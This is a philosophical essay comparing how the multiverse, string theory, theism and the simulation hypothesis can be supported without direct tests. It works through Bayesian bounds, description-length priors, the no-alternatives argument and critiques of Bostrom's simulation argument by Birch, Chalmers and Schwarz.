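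Stakes may also affect when we should *say* that we believe something. James pointed out that finding truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and people who weigh them differently will call a claim a belief at different levels of confidence, one at 60% and another at 95%. Some philosophers go further and argue that whether you know something can depend on how much you stand to lose if you are wrong. But none of this changes how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and someone who believes at 60% still has to accept a 40% chance of being wrong.

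People have to consider how probable an idea is once they use it to argue against another. A physicist who is only exploring the multiverse hypothesis doesn't have to say how likely it is. But if she uses it to answer the argument from fine-tuning, its probability matters, and being worth working on doesn't make it probable. Similarly, a believer may say, when asked for evidence, that religion isn't the sort of belief that needs it, and then object to geology lessons because they contradict Genesis. By objecting, he makes a claim about the age of rocks, and he needs the same kind of evidence for it as the geologist.

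## What can support a hypothesis that cannot be tested

If no observation could distinguish an idea from its rivals, whether the idea is a multiverse or a creed, its support has to come from somewhere else. People usually argue that the idea follows from a theory that has passed tests, that it is simple, that nobody has found an alternative, or that it claims very little. Anyone who accepts one of these reasons in physics should accept it in theology on the same terms.

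### Following from a tested theory

Almost all cosmologists believe that space continues beyond our horizon, though nobody can see it. Carroll points out that space could close on itself, like the surface of a globe, at about the size of the region we see, but that there is no evidence that it does. The horizon also depends on the observer's location, so astronomers in a distant galaxy could see regions that we can't. If space stopped at our horizon, we would have to be at its exact centre.

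A tested theory T supports an untested claim H through a simple inequality:

probability of H ≥ probability of T × probability of H if T is true

If we are 95% sure of standard cosmology, and 99% sure that space goes on if standard cosmology is right, we should be at least 94% sure that space goes on.

This only works if H follows from the part of the theory that passed the tests. The tests that Einstein's theory has passed don't support Carroll's invented claim that gravity will reverse in 2100, because he simply added it to the theory. Religious claims can have the same problem. Archaeologists have found an inscription that names Pontius Pilate, which supports the Gospels' claim that he governed Judea. It hardly supports the claim that Jesus rose from the dead, except by suggesting that the writers knew something about the time and place.

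The multiverse comes somewhere in between. Carroll says that many physicists took it more seriously when they realised that inflation and string theory, which they liked for other reasons, seem to predict it. Suppose a physicist thinks inflation is 60% likely to have happened, 70% likely to be eternal if it did, and that the string landscape is 30% likely to exist. If the last figure doesn't depend on the others, the probability of a multiverse with varying laws is about 13%. That is respectable for something nobody can see, but it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely theory the multiverse depends on.

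Physicists disagree about those theories too. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an online questionnaire from the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Inflation was the most popular explanation of the early universe's puzzles, with a slim majority. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures can't be generalised to all physicists.

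*Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* raises the question of whether other universes are only mathematical objects or get some indirect empirical support from being part of a successful theory. The inequality suggests that they get some support if physicists can't remove them without losing the theory's explanation of what we observe.

The same inequality means that if T implies H, someone who is sure that H is false has to reject T. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* argues that philosophers often reject many worlds because it conflicts with their fixed views about knowledge or reality. It compares them to someone who has to reject special relativity because it contradicts their theory of the passage of time. People who reject successful physics on such grounds have a poor record. But the comparison assumes that quantum mechanics implies many worlds, which physicists who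 favour other interpretations deny.

Theists who try to derive a claim about God from an established theory usually argue that the universe began to exist, so something must have caused it. But the Big Bang theory doesn't establish a beginning. In the same survey, 68.4% took "Big Bang" to mean a hot, dense state from which the universe evolved, and 20% took it to imply a singularity and a beginning of time. Even if time did begin, the theist needs two further premises that no physical theory supplies: that whatever begins has a cause, and that this cause was a mind.

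So theism doesn't have this kind of support, and neither do other fundamental ideas. General relativity didn't follow from Newton's theory, and needed its own evidence. Most theists would also say that the laws of nature follow from God, rather than the other way round. That may be true, but then the success of the laws supports theism only if we would expect such laws more from God than from anything else.

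### The length of a description

Theists and atheists disagree about whether God is simple, partly because they measure simplicity differently. One measure comes from the theory of computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, explains it in *Occam’s Razor*. We take the shortest computer program that predicts what we observe according to the hypothesis, count its length L in bits (binary digits), and set

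prior probability = 2⁻ᴸ

A 10-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit one at about 1 in a million. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so each of them has to get half as much probability. (To keep the total from going above 1, no program may be the beginning of another.)

By the same reasoning, a detail is worth adding to a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of the evidence by a larger factor than it lowers the prior. Suppose a coin comes up heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. A program with this sequence built in predicts it with certainty, while the hypothesis of a fair coin gives it a chance of 1 in 64. But storing the sequence takes six bits, which divides the program's prior by 64 and cancels the advantage. Without this penalty, we would conclude after every series of tosses that someone had fixed the coin.

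Yudkowsky compares two explanations of lightning, "Thor is angry" and Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Programmers find it far easier to simulate Maxwell's equations than a mind with emotions. "Thor is angry" sounds much simpler only because the listener already knows what anger is.

The Norse could fairly reply that they already knew there were people. Once a description of the world contains one angry mind, adding a second makes it only slightly longer, and most of the extra length comes from Thor's power to throw lightning. This reply doesn't work for a God who made everything, because there were no other minds to copy. The description must begin either with a mind or with laws that eventually produce minds, and beginning with laws looks shorter unless thinking is a basic ingredient of reality, as some theists hold.

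The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it, as Scott Alexander admitted about his own weights. Mathematicians have partly solved this problem. Anyone can translate between two general-purpose languages by adding a fixed translation program, so the lengths never differ by more than the length of that program. When scientists have a lot of data, the evidence soon outweighs this fixed difference. But there are no data for a hypothesis that nobody can test, and a translator of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed letters, could change its prior by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Length is therefore least reliable as a measure for untestable hypotheses, which depend on it most.

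"One God" and "one equation" are hard to compare for simplicity because both phrases are short labels. Einstein's equation for gravity is short, but its symbols stand for quantities that take a textbook to define. Physicists have at least written programs that solve it. Nobody has written a program for God, and many theists would say that nobody could, because God isn't a computation. If they are right, program length can't measure God's simplicity, so an atheist can't use it to give God a tiny prior probability, and a theist can't claim that God is the simplest hypothesis by the standard physicists use.

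An equation also doesn't determine everything we observe. If string theory has 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, it takes about 1,661 bits to specify which one we live in. We only need to identify the group that fits our measurements, but if the constants vary evenly across the solutions, that takes as many bits as writing the measurements down. The landscape of solutions is therefore simple if we count only the laws, but it may not be if we also count the bits needed to specify our place in it.

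"God wanted it" hides complexity in the same way. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of blaming a witch for the sequence 0101010101. We still have to say what she did, which takes as long as describing the sequence without her. A theist can shorten the description if God's goodness gives us reason to expect particular things, such as living creatures. The multiverse theorist shortens it in a similar way by pointing out that we could only find ourselves where life is possible, but neither side has shown how many bits this removes.

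### No alternatives

String theorists often say that theirs is the only serious candidate for a theory of all the forces. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether a long and unsuccessful search for rivals is evidence for a theory. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. There is some number of rival theories that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Nobody knows this number.
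2. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that a serious search would have found one. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few.
3. Scientists can't always pick the right theory when several fit the data. The fewer rivals there are, the more probable it is that the theory they have is right.
4. So a failed search raises the probability of the theory.

The proof takes little algebra. Let T mean that the theory is right and F that the search failed. Write yₖ for the probability that there are exactly k rivals, tₖ for the probability of T in that case, and fₖ for the probability of F in that case. Assume that once we know the number of rivals, the failed search tells us nothing more about the theory. Leaving aside how hard the problem is, which the full proof includes, we get

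P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over all pairs i < k, of yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

With fewer rivals, the theory is at least as likely to be right and the search at least as likely to fail. So neither bracket is ever negative, and neither is the sum. If both brackets are positive for at least one pair of numbers we consider possible, the sum is positive, which means F makes T more probable. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as she isn't certain of it.

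The proof doesn't establish how much the probability rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has either no rivals or nine, and that its chance of being right is 90% if it has none and 10% if it has nine. If there are no rivals, a search for them is bound to fail.

| Chance that there are no rivals | Chance that a search would miss all nine | Theory before the search | Theory after the search fails |
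|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 13% |

In the second row, the problem is so hard that the scientists would probably have found no rival theory even if one existed. Dawid and colleagues admit that a failed search may be better evidence that a problem is too difficult for us than that the theory is right. In the third row, the scientists thought from the start that rivals almost certainly existed.

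Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, concluded that the formal argument can guarantee only negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answered that the prior probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful field of research. The field's record is therefore crucial. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that experiments would find some form of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, because they knew of no other explanation that worked. Experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. If earlier theories in the same tradition have been confirmed in this way, the next one probably has few rivals.

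*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) doubts that string theory can rely on this record. Einstein checked general relativity against the orbit of Mercury while he was developing it, and other theories of gravity were in circulation at the time. Dawid's book on string theory used both the record and a third argument, that the theory unexpectedly explained things it wasn't designed for, such as the entropy of black holes. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid thinks the case for a theory becomes compelling when at least two of these arguments apply.

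van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, attacks step 3. He asks why the number of unknown rivals should affect the probability of the theory scientists have, since they don't pick theories at random. He offers a counterexample with ten equally probable hypotheses, the first five of which imply some background assumption. Ruling out the first makes the assumption less probable, and he argues that the second should therefore fall from 10% to about 9.9%, although it now has fewer rivals. But this counts the same evidence twice. Bayes's rule raises each of the nine survivors from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9, and the lower probability of the assumption follows from that. Unknown rivals matter because probabilities add up to 1, so any probability we give to rivals, including ones nobody has thought of, has to come from the theory we have.

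The physicist Carlo Rovelli raises a more damaging objection in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He says that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, the rival to string theory that he works on, also call their theory the only game in town. He adds that string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles, called supersymmetric particles, and should have become less confident when it found none. Joe Polchinski, a leading string theorist, nevertheless put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

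Recent work illustrates Rovelli's point about assumptions. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) studied the formulas for how likely particles are to scatter off each other in various ways. Beyond the usual principles of physics, they assumed that the formula falls off extremely fast at high energies and that, in certain parts of it, zeros appear only where consistency requires them. They proved that the only formulas left are two that string theorists found decades ago. The result is impressive, but the team says that extra zeros wouldn't be inconsistent, so a theory that has them is still possible. The proof also covers only the simplest approximation to scattering. *Where is tree-level heterotic string theory?* (2026) describes calculations that assumed less, in which two of the main string theories lay well inside the range of what was permitted.

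Even if string theory has no rivals, it doesn't give a unique description of the world. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) says that there are only a few consistent string theories in ten dimensions but a huge variety of possibilities for the four we observe. Many physicists also don't accept that the search for rivals has failed. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, about 19% of respondents favoured string theory as the theory of quantum gravity, and about 23% favoured one of its rivals. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that careful scientists seldom claim there are no alternatives to their theory. They usually say only that it is the best one available or, with some disappointment, the last one left.

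Scientists' searches for rival theories can also be narrow. The philosopher Kyle Stanford pointed out that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. For example, nobody in 1800 listed curved spacetime among the rivals to Newton's theory of gravity. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks we can learn something deep and important about science from this problem.

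A theologian can in principle argue in the same way that nothing else explains the universe, since the algebra applies to any subject. Dawid and colleagues considered extending their argument to philosophy, but saw that philosophical theories have no record of tests from which to estimate how many rivals there are. Theology has no such record either, and its history is discouraging, since natural selection turned out to be a rival to Paley's designer. For a long time, few people dared to join the search for godless explanations, because publishing them in Europe risked prison or worse. That search would probably have failed however many rivals there were, as in the second row of the table.

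Dawid and colleagues also restrict their argument by treating two theories as the same if they make the same predictions, and by concluding only that a theory will fit all our observations, not that it is true. Without this restriction, there would always be infinitely many rivals that no experiment could separate. So their argument can support string theory, which makes distinctive predictions, though they are far beyond the reach of today's experiments. It can't favour many worlds over an interpretation with the same predictions, or a God who leaves no observable trace over a universe without a God.

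Some physicists, like theologians, forget about unconceived alternatives. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that people had debated the classic arguments for God for centuries before anyone suggested Tegmark's mathematical universe as an answer. He concluded that even if Tegmark is wrong, there are probably many godless explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The same reasoning counts against physicists who say that only a multiverse could explain the cosmological constant.

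Carroll recommends reserving some probability for a theory that nobody has proposed. In the invented example that illustrated his argument, the discovery of a nonzero cosmological constant raised the probability of the multiverse to 54%. If we first reserve half of the total probability for an unknown theory, and give that theory a 20% chance of predicting a value like the one we observe, the multiverse's probability rises only to 22%. The earlier calculation based on Swinburne's formula gave a 98% probability that God exists, starting from a prior of 1 in 10. If we reserve one percentage point for a natural explanation of fine-tuning that nobody has thought of, that probability falls to 82%. Nobody knows how much to reserve, but neither side can justify reserving nothing.

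### The price of added detail

A claim is at least as probable as the same claim with more added to it. Suppose a creed adds ten doctrines to belief in a creator, and each has a probability of one half given that the creator exists and the earlier doctrines are true. The whole creed is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable than the existence of the creator. Someone who assigns a creator a probability of 10% should assign the creed about 0.01%. Each doctrine adds one bit to the creed's description length.

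Adding doctrines lowers their joint probability much less if they support one another. If each is 95% probable given the ones before, all ten together are about 60% probable. Christians may say that a God who loves people would probably make himself known to them, and that this makes later doctrines less surprising. The critic then has to say which doctrine she thinks improbable given the ones before, and why.

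The same arithmetic applies to physical models. A cosmologist who needs a particular kind of inflation, a particular version of string theory, a process that brings every solution into being, and a rule for counting observers has made four assumptions. If each halves the probability, together they divide it by 16. A detailed model can make sharper predictions, and an assumption that halves the prior offsets that reduction if it makes the evidence twice as probable. An untestable detail cannot do this, because it doesn't make the evidence any more probable.

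A fair comparison needs claims with about the same amount of detail, and it is easy to compare a vague version of one's own view with a detailed version of the other person's. "There may be regions of space with different laws" sounds much more sensible than "God sent an angel to dictate a book". But "there may be some intelligence behind the universe" also sounds more sensible than "our universe is one of 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of bubble in an eternally inflating space".

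Yudkowsky calls a related mistake "privileging the hypothesis". He imagines a murder in a city of a million people, with no useful clues. A detective suggests that the police consider whether one particular resident did it, though nothing points to him more than to anyone else. If each piece of evidence doubles the odds that he is guilty, it takes about 20 pieces to make him more likely guilty than not. After 17 of them he would still have only about a 12% chance of being guilty. So the police need most of the evidence before he is worth discussing. If they start with his name and look for facts that fit, they skip the step of gathering that evidence, and they may later find it suspicious that he and the killer both have brown hair.

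Yudkowsky criticises the argument that because biologists haven't explained everything, intelligent design may be right. A gap in biology is a reason to consider all the possible explanations, most of which are biological. It gives no reason to single out a designer, let alone the God of one religion.

We can ask the same question about physics, namely why people singled out a particular hypothesis. A tested theory led physicists to consider regions beyond our horizon, while the string landscape came out of a long attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. That attempt is a good reason to look at string theory, but it doesn't prove that physicists have looked at the best candidates first. Young physicists learn the theories their teachers work on, and an idea can stay prominent partly for that reason.

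Believers can reply that their claims are not arbitrary, because tradition can be evidence. If people have said for centuries that a certain hill was the site of an ancient town, archaeologists should consider it a more likely site than other hills, because the memory may go back to people who lived there. A religious tradition deserves attention for the same reason, if it would have been less likely to arise had its claims been false. How much attention it deserves depends on how easily people come to hold such beliefs when they are false. This must happen fairly often, since many traditions contradict one another. Still, it would be unfair to treat a religion with a long history as a new invention.

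### Four claims compared

| Claim | Follows from a tested theory? | Short description? | Have people searched and found no rival? | Few added details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space continues beyond our horizon | Almost | Yes, since an edge would need describing | The main rival, a space that closes on itself at about our horizon, has no evidence for it | Yes |
| The string landscape | Partly, through inflation, but string theory itself is unconfirmed | Perhaps for the laws, but not if we count our address | Only under disputed assumptions | No |
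| A creator, with nothing else specified | No | Nobody has found a way to measure it | No, since a multiverse and an unexplained universe are rivals | Yes, but it predicts very little |
| A specific creed | No, though archaeologists can check some of its history | Longer than for the creator alone | No, since other creeds are rivals | No |

Someone who believes in space beyond the horizon and doubts the other three claims has a good case. The landscape and the bare creator are harder to rank. The landscape has some connection with tested physics, while the creator involves fewer separate assumptions. Description length might have settled the matter, but we can't yet apply it fairly to either. A person could reasonably prefer one to the other, but these four considerations don't justify calling one a serious hypothesis and the other a superstition.

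Comparing the multiverse and intelligent design only with each other may also be a mistake. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, the most common explanation for why the constants of nature suit life, at 26%, was that they are brute facts with no further explanation. The multiverse and intelligent design together got 28.8%. In a survey of philosophers, 32% chose brute fact. That answer adds no new entities, but it leaves every constant to be specified separately.

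A creed includes the claim that there is a creator, so it can never be more probable than that claim. General arguments for a creator can't close the gap between the two probabilities, but evidence for the creed's particular claims, especially about events that people say they witnessed, could narrow it.

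## The simulation hypothesis as a test of consistency

The simulation hypothesis is the hardest case for anyone who dismisses God but enjoys scientific speculation. Simulators would be persons who made our world and stand outside its laws, whereas other universes would only be more nature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, points out that simulators could watch everything we do, override the laws of nature and give us another life in a different simulation after we die. He recalls a lifelong atheist who called his simulation argument the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard and immediately became an agnostic. Hossenfelder also compared the hypothesis to religion when she called it "tech-bro monotheism", though she meant it as an insult.

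### Bostrom's three possibilities

Bostrom published his argument in 2003. It assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, as a brain is. A civilisation far more advanced than ours could then simulate the lives of its ancestors so well that the simulated people couldn't tell. It wouldn't have to compute every atom, because it could fill in details only when somebody looked, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. It would also have so much computing power that it could run a vast number of these simulations with a tiny part of it. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these is true:

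- extinction: almost no civilisation at our stage lasts long enough to build such computers;
- abstention: almost none of the civilisations that build them want to simulate their ancestors;
- simulation: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reason is a simple formula:

share of people who live in simulations = (fp × fI × N) ÷ (fp × fI × N + 1)

Here fp is the share of civilisations that mature, meaning that they get such computers. fI is the share of mature civilisations that are interested in running the simulations, and N is the average number that each interested one runs. The formula counts the same number of people in every history, real or simulated, and the 1 stands for a civilisation's own real history. Suppose that fp and fI are both 0.1 and N is 1,000. Out of 100 civilisations, 10 mature and one of those is interested. It runs 1,000 simulations,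 so there are 1,000 simulated histories and 100 real ones, and the simulated share is 10/11, or about 91%.

If N is very large, the share is almost always close to either 0% or 100%. With an N of a billion, it stays below 1% only if fewer than about one civilisation in a hundred billion both matures and takes an interest in running simulations.

Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle to get from this share to a probability about ourselves. If you learn that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, and you have no other evidence about whether you carry it, you should think it 60% likely that you do. Likewise, if 91% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience shows which group you belong to, you should be 91% sure that you live in one.

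Someone who gives extinction and abstention a combined probability of 70% therefore has at least 30% left for the third possibility, and nearly all of that becomes her probability of living in a simulation. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no figure. He has noticed that many people find one of the three possibilities obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 25%, and Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, has put it between 0.1% and 1%.

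### Powerful aliens

In 2011, Will Newsome raised the question of consistency on LessWrong, a website about reasoning for which Yudkowsky had written many of the best-known essays. Many people there took the simulation argument seriously, and some also took Tegmark's mathematical universe seriously, yet they called themselves atheists and treated the debate about theism as closed. By theism, Newsome meant the general idea that some agent, rather than an impersonal process, made our universe, not belief in Jehovah specifically. He thought the arguments against it were much less convincing than he had grown up believing.

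Yudkowsky answered that people who believe in simulators believe in "powerful aliens, not deities". He relied on a definition he had taken from the writer Richard Carrier and defended in *Excluding the Supernatural*. On this definition, an explanation is supernatural if it appeals to a mind that can't be reduced to parts that aren't minds. If we met a tree spirit and a microscope showed that she was made of quarks and electrons, we would stop thinking of her as supernatural. A programmer who runs our world and has a brain made of particles would also be part of nature, though not of ours.

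A critic on the site called this special pleading and said that Yudkowsky seemed to have tailored the definition to spare simulators the criticism that theism receives. The critic added that people who refuse to treat mind as basic are often happy to treat computation or mathematics as basic. The critic also thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent because he rejected the idea that God made the world look exactly as if life had evolved, on the grounds that real evolution is a simpler explanation, but didn't reject in the same way Bostrom's idea that simulators compute just enough detail to make our world look real. Yudkowsky replied that a simulator is a simpler assumption than God because it is reducible, and that faking the evidence for evolution to rescue an old story requires more specification than approximating physics in general. Another reader objected that few modern believers think of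 God in the way this reply assumes.

The charge of special pleading seems only partly fair. The effects of strokes and anaesthetics, for example, are reasons to doubt that any mind is basic, and they have nothing to do with protecting simulators. But Yudkowsky argues in his essay that for every irreducible God there is a possible alien, made of parts, who would behave in the same way. Archaeologists can test whether Jehovah parted the Red Sea by looking for the remains of an army, and it hardly matters to them whether Jehovah is a basic mind or "a Dark Lord of the Matrix". The same evidence therefore counts for or against either kind of maker, and the definition can only justify giving them different priors. The definition also leaves out some gods. Hobbes thought that God was physical, and the Greek gods were part of how people explained nature.

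In another online discussion, one person later gave a reply that doesn't depend on definitions. Religions claim to know in detail what their gods are like, what they want and how we should live, whereas people who take simulators seriously admit that they know almost nothing about them. This is a good reason to be less confident in a creed than in the bare simulation hypothesis, because adding detail to a claim makes it less probable. But it is no reason to prefer simulators to a creator about whom nobody claims to know anything. The other person in the discussion said that some religious thinkers, including Zen Buddhists and recent Protestant theologians, are also fairly modest about what lies behind the world.

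Simulation theorists also add details. Bostrom suggests that a very famous person might have an extra reason to suspect that she lives in a simulation, since simulators may well find her more interesting than the rest of us. Like Swinburne's account of God's reasons, this is a guess about what our makers want.

### Birch on hands and computers

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argued that anyone who uses Bostrom's argument has to be a selective sceptic. Birch pointed to three claims that can't all be true:

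- We have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- We have no good evidence for anything that would show that we don't live in a simulation, such as that we have real human hands.
- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computing because his formula is useful only if advanced civilisations really could run huge numbers of simulations. He also needs us to lack evidence about our own bodies, because the indifference principle applies only to people who have nothing else to go on. If 60% of people had a certain stretch of DNA and it turned out to cause red hair, you would look in a mirror to judge whether you had it, instead of relying on the percentage. Yet it seems odd to trust physicists about what a planet-sized computer could do while doubting that we have hands.

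If Bostrom concedes that we have evidence about our hands, he can still say that extinction, abstention or simulation is true. But he can't say that we probably live in a simulation, because that evidence counts against it.

If he instead gives up the evidence about computing, which is close to his own answer to the objection, at least one of his three possibilities still holds, whether or not we live in a simulation. If we do, then people can run simulations and we are in one, which is one of the three. If we don't, our evidence about computers is sound and his original reasoning applies.

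Birch allows this for the sake of argument but denies that it tells us how probable it is that we live in a simulation. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the DNA are reliably told how common it is. You hear that 60% of people carry it. If you carry it, the figure may be wrong, so you can't use it to work out how likely you are to be a carrier. If you have reason to think you aren't a carrier, you can trust the figure, but then you have other evidence about whether you carry the DNA and shouldn't use the indifference principle. Likewise, our evidence about computers is reliable if we don't live in a simulation but may be worthless if we do.

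Birch seems to be right. The second half of Bostrom's answer is about people who don't live in a simulation, so it excludes simulated people, however many there are. Birch adds that this version of the argument starts from a general doubt about our senses, which Bostrom wanted to avoid. It would also have to rule out other strange ideas, such as that we are brains in vats or that a demon deceives us, without ruling out simulators.

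The remaining option is to say that we do know more about computing than about our bodies. Birch considers three ways to defend this.

The limits of computing depend on what a computer is made of, and they need not be the same inside a simulation as outside it. Bostrom mentions that a computer made of plasma or nuclear matter might be much faster than ours, and the laws of physics outside a simulation could differ from the laws inside it.

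A better defence is that a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the real one that runs it, so the computers we see set a minimum for the power of the computers outside. Birch replies that simulators could make an observer believe in powerful machines just by giving that one observer the right experiences, without building a powerful virtual machine, as a film-maker can show a palace without building one. A simulated person could infer only that someone in the outside world managed to run at least one simulation.

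The third defence comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose that a person and a brain in a vat have exactly the same experiences, and that the person's beliefs about the world are well founded. If you know this, you can't tell which of the two you are, but you can still trust your beliefs about physics, because both of them live in the same world and believe the same things about it. Selective scepticism is reasonable in this case, but only because their experiences match exactly. If you know that bananas look a different colour to the brain in the vat, doubting which one you are means doubting the colour of bananas.

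Bostrom supposes only that simulators would produce experiences of the same general sort as particular people's, not exact copies of them. His selective scepticism would still be reasonable if we had grounds for thinking that simulators tell their creatures the truth about physics, but Birch says we have none.

Some defenders of the argument appeal to prior probabilities. If you learned, before knowing who you are, that there is one real history and nine simulations of similar ones, and that a woman in one of the ten owns a green bicycle, you would have no reason to expect her in the real history more than in any of the simulations. You would therefore think it 90% likely that she lives in a simulation. If you then found out that you are that woman, you couldn't use the bicycle as proof that you are real. This is probably the best repair of the argument, but it depends on giving certain possible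 worlds equal priors. People who judge those priors differently won't accept the conclusion, whatever engineers discover about computers.

### Chalmers's defence

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) defends the view from his book *Reality+* that people in a complete simulation would be right about most things. They would really have hands and tables, though these would ultimately consist of computation. He says the simulation hypothesis is roughly equivalent to combining the older ideas that somebody created the world and that computation underlies physics.

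If Chalmers is right, someone can suspect that she lives in a simulation without doubting that she has hands. That removes half of Birch's difficulty. The other half remains, because the number of simulations depends on computers in the world outside. The philosopher Susan Schneider suggested that simulators might deceive us with fake laws of physics. Chalmers answered that this wouldn't deceive us, because our beliefs are about our own world, not theirs. But then our beliefs about computers are also about our own world, and we can't infer from them how many simulations anyone is running outside it.

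He deals with this in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, much as Bostrom does. If our evidence about computing power isn't badly misleading, the original argument works. If it is, the most likely reason is that we live in a simulation. This last step is doubtful, since scientists may simply have made a mistake about what computers can do.

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, says he doesn't take the simulation hypothesis seriously. According to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone would want to simulate whole worlds, and suspects that feelings depend on living cells, perhaps on the electrical oscillations that ions cause as they cross neurons' membranes. A computer could represent these oscillations without having them. Chalmers answers that simulators would have the same motives as people who run simulations today, such as science and engineering.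 He also thinks consciousness depends on the pattern of the oscillations, and that the parts of a computer really do affect each other in that pattern.

Chalmers then argues that even Godfrey-Smith should take the hypothesis seriously. If there is a 10% chance that simulated people could be conscious, and an independent 10% chance that civilisations would then create many of them, there is a 1% chance that most people like us live in simulations. This is reasonable, but Adelstein defended the prior probability of God by multiplying chances in the same way, and Alexander answered with his magical gremlins. Anyone who accepts this method for simulations should also accept it when a theist uses it, and then argue about the numbers.

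### Schwarz's low prior

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) thinks we should give the simulation hypothesis a very low prior probability. Our evidence can't rule out that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that you are really Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating this page. We ignore such ideas anyway, and we have to, because learning from experience requires a very low prior for worlds in which experience misleads us. Schwarz thinks most simulations are worlds of this kind.

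He allows that Chalmers may be right that simulated people have real hands and tables. In that case, he argues, simulators belong with other hidden additions to the world, such as a café full of angels made of ectoplasm who never interact with ordinary matter. He can't rule out the angels but doesn't take them seriously, and he thinks we shouldn't multiply layers of reality without necessity either. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes in simulators, but thinks that is the right way to treat sceptics.

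He also thinks our experience is somewhat more probable if we don't live in a simulation. Our experiences are rich and orderly, while most programs that could generate a person's experiences would make them poor and chaotic. If someone replies that simulators would want an orderly world, he asks how we could know what they want, or even that anyone is running the computer. Theists who argue from fine-tuning face the same question about God.

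Boltzmann brains illustrate Schwarz's objection to Bostrom's argument. Suppose physics leads us to expect many of them with experiences exactly like ours, so that by the indifference principle we are probably among them. According to the same physics, we live on a planet, which isn't true of a brain floating in space. So if everything we think we know about physics is correct, the probability that we are Boltzmann brains is zero. We have to give up either that physics or the indifference principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. He thinks the same objection applies to the simulation argument. In the simplest version, our knowledge of technology leads us to expect simulated people in the future, but we know that we don't live in the future.

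Schwarz concedes that his argument is less decisive if Chalmers is right. Our methods might then be reliable about what exists in our world and unreliable only about whether anything exists beyond it, so someone could consistently believe in simulators on the basis of evidence about computers. Schwarz doesn't find this view plausible.

If his prior is right, evidence about computers can't do much to change it. Suppose a civilisation outside any simulation has an even chance of finding that powerful computers are possible. Even if every simulated civilisation finds this, the discovery is only twice as probable in a simulation as outside one, so it can raise a probability of one in a million only to about two in a million. Bostrom would say the starting figure should be much higher, because in a world with many simulations most people are in one. So they disagree mainly about priors, as Swinburne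 and his critics did about God.

Schwarz's position is at least consistent, because his rule against extra layers applies to any maker outside our world. A theist could answer that God is necessary to explain the world, but a believer in simulators can say something similar. According to *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, Chalmers thinks that arguments from design might point to a designer one level of reality below ours rather than to God. A selective sceptic can't use Schwarz's rule to reject God and exempt simulators from it.

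### Makers who could hide

Bostrom argues that the simulation hypothesis can be tested. The simulators could make a window appear in front of you, with a message saying that you live in a simulation and a link for further information. He also says we can find indirect evidence. If we discovered some danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation, extinction would become more probable and simulation less so. If we gave extinction, abstention and simulation a probability of one third each and then learned that extinction was false, the other two would rise to one half each.

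This answer is fair, but a theist can also say that God could appear in the sky. Most theists can't match the indirect evidence, although it helps only if Bostrom's three-way argument is sound.

Some physicists have proposed looking for signs that space is a grid, which might show up in the directions of very energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom is doubtful, because he thinks that simulators would have better methods than a grid and could fake the results or edit the memory of anyone who noticed something odd. A failed search would therefore be almost no evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Galton similarly found that a defender of prayer could explain away the early deaths of kings.

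The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that simulators who want to study how ordinary civilisations develop might shut us down once we learn we are in a simulation. Such simulators would prefer us not to run a decisive test, even if we found one. Anyone who ridiculed Swinburne's explanation of why God would ignore the prayer trial should examine Greene's argument just as critically.

Bostrom judges reports of glitches in the simulation by the same standard that sceptics usually apply to reports of miracles. He says we should expect such reports whether or not we live in a simulation, because people hallucinate, misremember and lie.

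### Which differences matter

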